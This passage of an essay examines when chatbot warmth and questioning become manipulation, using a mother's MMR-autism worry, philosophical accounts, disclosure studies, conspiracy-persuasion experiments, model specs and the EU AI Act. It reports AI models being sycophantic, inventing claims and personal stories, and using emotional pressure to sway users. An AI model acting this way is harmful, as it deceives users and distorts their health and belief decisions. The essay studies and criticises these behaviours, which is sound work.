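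With no special instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first made them much less sycophantic but often colder. The researchers then told four of the models to be both firm and proportionately warm. The table shows how often two of those four failed on each measure.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor response to feelings | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: poor response to feelings |
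|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 64% | 5.5% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7% | 42% | 3% | 15.5% |
| Firm and warm | 25% | Under 1% | 8% | Under 1% |

The combined instructions kept most of the gain in firmness and avoided the coldness. But all four models were 5 to 18 points more sycophantic than with the accuracy instructions, even though both sets had the same rules about holding a position under pressure. This suggests that asking for warmth still makes current models somewhat more sycophantic, although other differences in wording may have contributed.

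Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the combined instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. They also note that no training method has yet proved a reliable cure for sycophancy. Because an AI played the users, the study couldn't test whether real people would like a warm, firm chatbot as much as one that gives in.

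## When warmth and questioning become manipulation

Even a warm and accurate correction can be open to criticism. Suppose the mother tells a chatbot about her guilt over her nephew, it responds kindly, and by the end she no longer believes that the MMR vaccine caused his autism. If the kindness changed her mind, she may later feel that the chatbot manipulated her instead of reasoning with her. Manipulation is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

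### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which forces or threatens them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys attempts to define what lies between the two, none of which fits every case.

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked the way people imagine. But this definition misses most everyday manipulation, which leaves people able to deliberate. When a relative makes a mother feel guilty, she can still weigh the guilt along with everything else. A looser definition counts any influence other than giving reasons, but it would make dressing smartly for a job interview manipulation.

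Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By this definition, a website that exploits a bias its visitors don't know they have is manipulating them, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone isn't, because both the nagging and its purpose are obvious.

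Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argued that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, makes Othello falsely believe that his wife is unfaithful and feel groundless jealousy. Charm is harder to explain this way, because someone can charm you into wanting to please them without necessarily giving you a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. Noggle has since widened the account to cover other mistakes, such as giving in against one's better judgment.

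In Michael Klenk's 2022 account, manipulators are careless about whether their chosen method of influence helps the other person see reasons for what they want that person to think, feel or do. But suppose the mother's brother says he will stop visiting unless she vaccinates her daughter. This looks like emotional blackmail, even though he is careful to make her see a reason, and the reason is real because she would miss him.

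The brother's threat fits a further view, that some manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. A chatbot could put similar pressure on someone who had grown fond of it by writing "I'd be so disappointed if you said no."

Anne Barnhill suggests that, in practice, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. Complaints about warm chatbots are usually about trust.

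### The charge against a warm correction

The charge can be set out in four premises:

1. The chatbot shows care that it may not have.
2. This makes the mother trust it more.
3. Her trust, and not the reasons it gives, changes her belief.
4. Influence of that kind is manipulative.

People disagree about whether a chatbot can care about anyone, but a reply that only shows understanding doesn't depend on the answer. "It breaks my heart too" does depend on it, because it describes the chatbot's own feelings. The developer has no good evidence that the sentence is true, so the chatbot shouldn't use it to win a user's trust, even if the user would discount it. A chatbot that says its own son was in hospital with measles is lying. A warm reply doesn't need either kind of claim.

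The evidence that warmth raises trust is mixed. People trusted agreeable chatbots more than an objective one, but the affirming doctor's small advantage in trust over the plain-spoken one could have been due to chance.

The evidence is weakest for the premise that trust is what persuades people. The experiments on facts and rapport suggest that facts explain most of the change in conspiracy beliefs and that trust in AI makes only a modest difference. In Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, some of the people who were not persuaded complained that the AI wasn't objective, and others that its evidence was thin.

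Trust can also be a good reason to believe someone. The mother can't run a study of MMR herself, so she has to rely on somebody's report. If she trusts the chatbot because its sources checked out last time, her trust is evidence that it is right, but trust based on its kindness about her nephew is very weak evidence.

Whether influence through misplaced trust is manipulative depends partly on how manipulation is defined. Noggle would call it manipulative if the chatbot tried to make her trust it more than it deserves. On the hidden-influence view, it would be manipulative if she couldn't easily notice how the warmth was influencing her. A kind tone is easy to notice, but its effect on her judgment may not be.

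A chatbot may also have no intentions, which makes it harder to call what it does manipulation. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different designs and keeps whichever gets people to do more of what its owner wants. It might settle on methods that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say such a system manipulates only in a loose sense. Klenk's account applies more directly, since it requires a lack of concern for reasons rather than a plan to mislead. A company that trains a model to give whatever replies users rate highly, without checking why they like them, comes close to what Klenk describes.

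The daughter's health doesn't settle the matter either. Most philosophers in this debate think manipulation can be wrong even when it helps the person, though a large enough benefit may justify it. Tricking a friend into staying away from an abusive partner may be right on balance, but an honest way would be better. With MMR there is an honest way, because the evidence supports the vaccine.

### Does courtesy only get reasons a hearing?

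The best defence of a warm correction is that warmth can help someone consider reasons without replacing them. A mother who feels accused may spend the conversation defending herself and never consider the evidence on how often autism occurs in unvaccinated children. If a kind opening calms her enough to consider it, then on this view the evidence changes her belief, and the kindness only makes it easier for her to think about it.

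Researchers could test this defence by giving people strong or weak arguments in a warm or a cold tone. If warmth makes people more willing to consider reasons, it should help strong arguments more than weak ones, because people who listen properly will notice when an argument is poor. If warmth persuades people in place of reasons, it should help weak arguments at least as much as strong ones.

Nobody has run this experiment on AI corrections. The existing results don't clearly support either side, because warmth added very little to belief change. They do make the charge of manipulation less serious for factual beliefs, since a kind tone can't have manipulated many people if it barely affected what they believed. This reasoning doesn't apply to stories about immigrants, because the story itself changes attitudes.

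The defence also applies only when the chatbot then gives reasons. If it comforts the mother and then tells her to trust it, she has no reasons to consider.

### Questions with a hidden destination

Questions raise a separate problem because they can lead a person to a conclusion the questioner has already chosen. A counsellor who uses motivational interviewing asks more about the reasons for change than about the reasons against it. The client may think the conversation is open when the counsellor has an outcome in mind.

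William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, deny that it is a way of tricking people into doing what they don't want to do. In their view, a counsellor can draw out only motivation that is already there, and the client remains free to decide. But they recognize that practitioners could use the method for their own benefit. In the 2013 edition of *Motivational Interviewing*, they added compassion, a commitment to the client's welfare, to their description of the method's spirit. They explained that a skilled salesperson could work in partnership with customers, draw out their goals and respect their right to decide, all to make a sale.

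They also advise counsellors to stay neutral on some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney, and help the client explore both sides equally. Most health workers don't see vaccination as that kind of decision, because the evidence favours it and a child bears the risk. Steering the mother is easier to justify when it serves her daughter rather than a clinic's target, and easier still when she knows about it. A chatbot could say, "I think the vaccine is the safer choice for her, but it's your decision. What worries you about measles?"

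Critics also complain that street epistemologists question other people's beliefs but not their own. Almost anyone becomes less sure of a belief when someone keeps asking how they know. If a chatbot questions the mother about MMR but never questions the father who trusts the vaccine, she may come to doubt her belief because she was questioned, not because her reasons are weak. Practitioners reply that they would change their own minds for good reasons and will discuss their beliefs if asked, but the mother may not know she can ask.

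A chatbot can make the exchange more equal by answering its own questions. After asking what would change her mind, it could say that it would change its answer if large, careful studies found more autism among vaccinated children than among similar unvaccinated ones. She would then know what it believes and what its belief depends on.

A chatbot can also use questions to withhold an answer. A teacher who holds back a solution usually isn't manipulating the students, because they know there is one and came to learn how to find it. The mother came because she was worried about her daughter. If the chatbot has good evidence and only asks questions, she may conclude that nobody knows whether MMR causes autism. The chatbot could avoid this by saying at the start that large studies have tested the question and that she can ask for the results at any time.

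### Would it survive disclosure?

One practical test for manipulation is whether a technique would still work if the person knew about it. In the usual conspiracy experiment, the researchers told participants that they were studying how people and AI discuss complicated topics, but not that the AI had instructions to persuade them. On accounts where a hidden aim counts as manipulative, this omission is a problem even though participants knew they were talking to an AI.

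To test whether the concealment mattered, Costello and colleagues told 132 people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them that their conspiracy belief wasn't true. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 when the aim stayed hidden. The difference could be due to chance, and disclosure could plausibly make the AI anywhere from about 6 points less persuasive to 2.5 points more. Most of the effect probably survives disclosure, although a moderate loss is possible.

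The instructions that disclosed the AI's aim still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", which is hard to reconcile with that aim. They also didn't explain how the AI would pursue it. Nobody has tested what happens if the AI also says, "I'll start by showing that I understand you, because that may make you more willing to listen."

Still, the experiment gives developers little reason to think an AI must hide its aim to persuade. Hiding it can be wrong even when it makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose a chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. Even if it changed few minds, the users would have had no chance to refuse.

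Disclosing that a message comes from an AI may even help. The Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing message when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. They were also more willing to share counterarguments and look for more, and they felt less animosity toward the other side.

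People can object to influence even when it is open and effective. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, an experiment with 1,800 people in the US and Britain, reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. So a developer has to consider whether a technique would still work if users knew about it, and also whether they would accept it.

Disclosure alone also doesn't rule out manipulation. Nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative even though they are usually obvious to the person on the receiving end. The test works better for lies. A chatbot's story about its sick son stops being persuasive as soon as the mother learns that it has no son.

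### Would it work as well for a falsehood?

A technique that works equally well for true and false claims gives people no protection from a persuader who is wrong or dishonest. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI conversations as a whole have this problem, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. More than nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

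| Model | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

All figures are points on a 0-to-100 scale. In every row but the third, the AI was allowed to make things up. The experiments had no control group that discussed a different topic, but general drift in the ratings couldn't explain why belief rose in one group and fell in the other.

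When the AI could lie, it promoted falsehoods about as well as it corrected them, except that corrections produced more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

People also liked the misleading AI. In the first experiment, they rated it as more collaborative than the debunking one (0.83 versus 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2) and thought its arguments were stronger. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one (0.52 versus 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). According to one sentence in the paper, the debunking AI got the higher ratings when all four experiments were pooled, but this conflicts with these results and with the paper's own discussion.

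This is probably because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with a suspicion they already had. The mother could have the same experience with a chatbot that told her she was right to worry about MMR. She couldn't judge the chatbot's honesty by how pleasant the conversation was or how much she came to trust it, just as polite acknowledgment didn't reliably distinguish advisers who argued for right answers from those who argued for wrong ones.

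Honest use of evidence gives true claims an advantage, even though made-up facts also persuaded people. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the fall about as large as before. In 15 percent of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory under this rule, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information.

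A rule of honesty doesn't keep warmth from becoming manipulation. Suppose a chatbot tells a mother who is worried about vaccines, "You're frightened of the same thing happening to her." That statement is true whether the chatbot goes on to correct the mother's belief or strengthen it, and someone who wanted to scare her away from vaccines could open with the same words. The words aren't manipulative in themselves, but they should accompany evidence rather than replace it.

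True stories have the same weakness. The mother's belief began with one, since her nephew really was diagnosed a few weeks after his shot. If the chatbot answers with a real child who nearly died of measles, it should also say how often measles is that serious. Otherwise it would be asking her to judge a risk from one vivid case, which is how she went wrong the first time.

Honesty about individual claims isn't a complete safeguard. Even under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, partly by choosing facts that pointed to a false conclusion. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell the mother that MMR can cause seizures but leave out that they are rare. The damage was reversible in the short run. In the first experiment, another AI corrected the false claims right afterwards, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started.

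A model can also refuse to take part. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. The other three models in that experiment mostly complied, so users can't assume that a chatbot will refuse to mislead them.

### Does she learn that it disagrees?

The last test is whether the chatbot is candid about its own view. A chatbot that thinks the mother is wrong can begin gently, but it should make sure she learns that it disagrees. Otherwise she may leave falsely believing that it agreed with her or had no view, and she may repeat that to others as an AI's verdict.

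A canvasser or counsellor might reasonably save a disagreement for later in the hour, but a chatbot's user can stop at any moment, so a chatbot that waits until the sixth message may never get to disagree. One sentence near the start is enough, and it leaves plenty of room to listen: "I don't think the vaccine caused his autism, and I'd like to understand why it looks that way to you."

The table applies the three tests to replies she might get. The entries are judgments based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested most of these replies directly.

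| Reply to the mother | Would it survive disclosure? | Would it work as well for a falsehood? | Does she learn that the chatbot disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt rebuttal | Yes | No, if every claim has to be accurate | Yes |
| Affirming or receptive reply with the same facts | Probably | The kind wording would, but the facts wouldn't | Yes |
| Motivational interviewing reply | Probably, if the chatbot admits which way it leans | Yes, until it gives the facts | Only if she accepts its offer of information |
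| Questions and nothing else | Unclear | Probably | No |
| "It breaks my heart too" | Doubtful | Yes | Not from this sentence |
| A story about the chatbot's own sick son | No | Yes | Perhaps, but through a lie |

Small changes would fix most of the weak entries. The motivational reply would pass the candor test if the chatbot stated its view before offering to explain it. The questions would pass if the chatbot said what it thinks and why. The chatbot can't keep the invented son, but it could tell a real family's story and cite the source, or ask her to imagine a family, as long as it says which it is doing. Lying wouldn't have gained much anyway, since the chatbot that posed as a teacher called Nicole was no more persuasive than one that introduced itself as an AI.

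### What developers and the law say

In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI commits not to allow any use of them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. The commitment doesn't define manipulation. Under the more practical standard in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

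Correcting the mother about MMR is compatible with this standard if she raised the subject and the chatbot gives her the evidence. It is less clear how the standard applies to a chatbot that a health agency sets up to increase vaccination. OpenAI lets outside developers give its models instructions, and the *Model Spec* notes that users may not know about these instructions or share the developer's goals. In that case, the mother can't learn this chatbot's purpose from the model's published general rules, so the chatbot or the agency would have to tell her.

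Later changes address warm corrections more directly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added examples of how to acknowledge distressed people's feelings without reinforcing their ungrounded beliefs. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Together, these changes allow a chatbot to respond to the mother's guilt as long as it doesn't accept her explanation of the autism.

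Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about methods. It allows Claude to change people's beliefs through legitimate means such as evidence and sound arguments, but it allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also includes a version of the disclosure test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

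Under its constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may frame things compassionately and choose what to emphasize, but it may not mislead, and where the evidence is clear it should generally say so plainly. This allows the affirming reply to the mother and counts against one that only asks questions. Emphasis is harder to judge. Leading with the danger of measles is an accurate and relevant appeal to fear, but dwelling on it after the mother has understood would start to look like pressure.

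These documents describe what the companies intend, but a model may not always comply. Researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, released the month after the constitution, to promote conspiracy theories. It did so in 97 percent of those conversations, and about 41 percent of the claims it made while doing so were false.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it covers much less. Article 5 bans an AI system only if several conditions hold together:

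- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An honest, empathetic correction about MMR meets none of the conditions that matter most. It gives the mother information she lacked, and a vaccinated child is less likely to come to harm. A chatbot that made up a child's death to frighten her away from the vaccine could meet all of them if her daughter was then likely to catch measles. A company couldn't avoid the second condition just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's decisions, because the effect is enough.

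Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fear for a child is not one of these. The article also doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters the mother or claims to be heartbroken, if no significant harm is likely to follow. In those cases she depends mostly on rules developers set for themselves.
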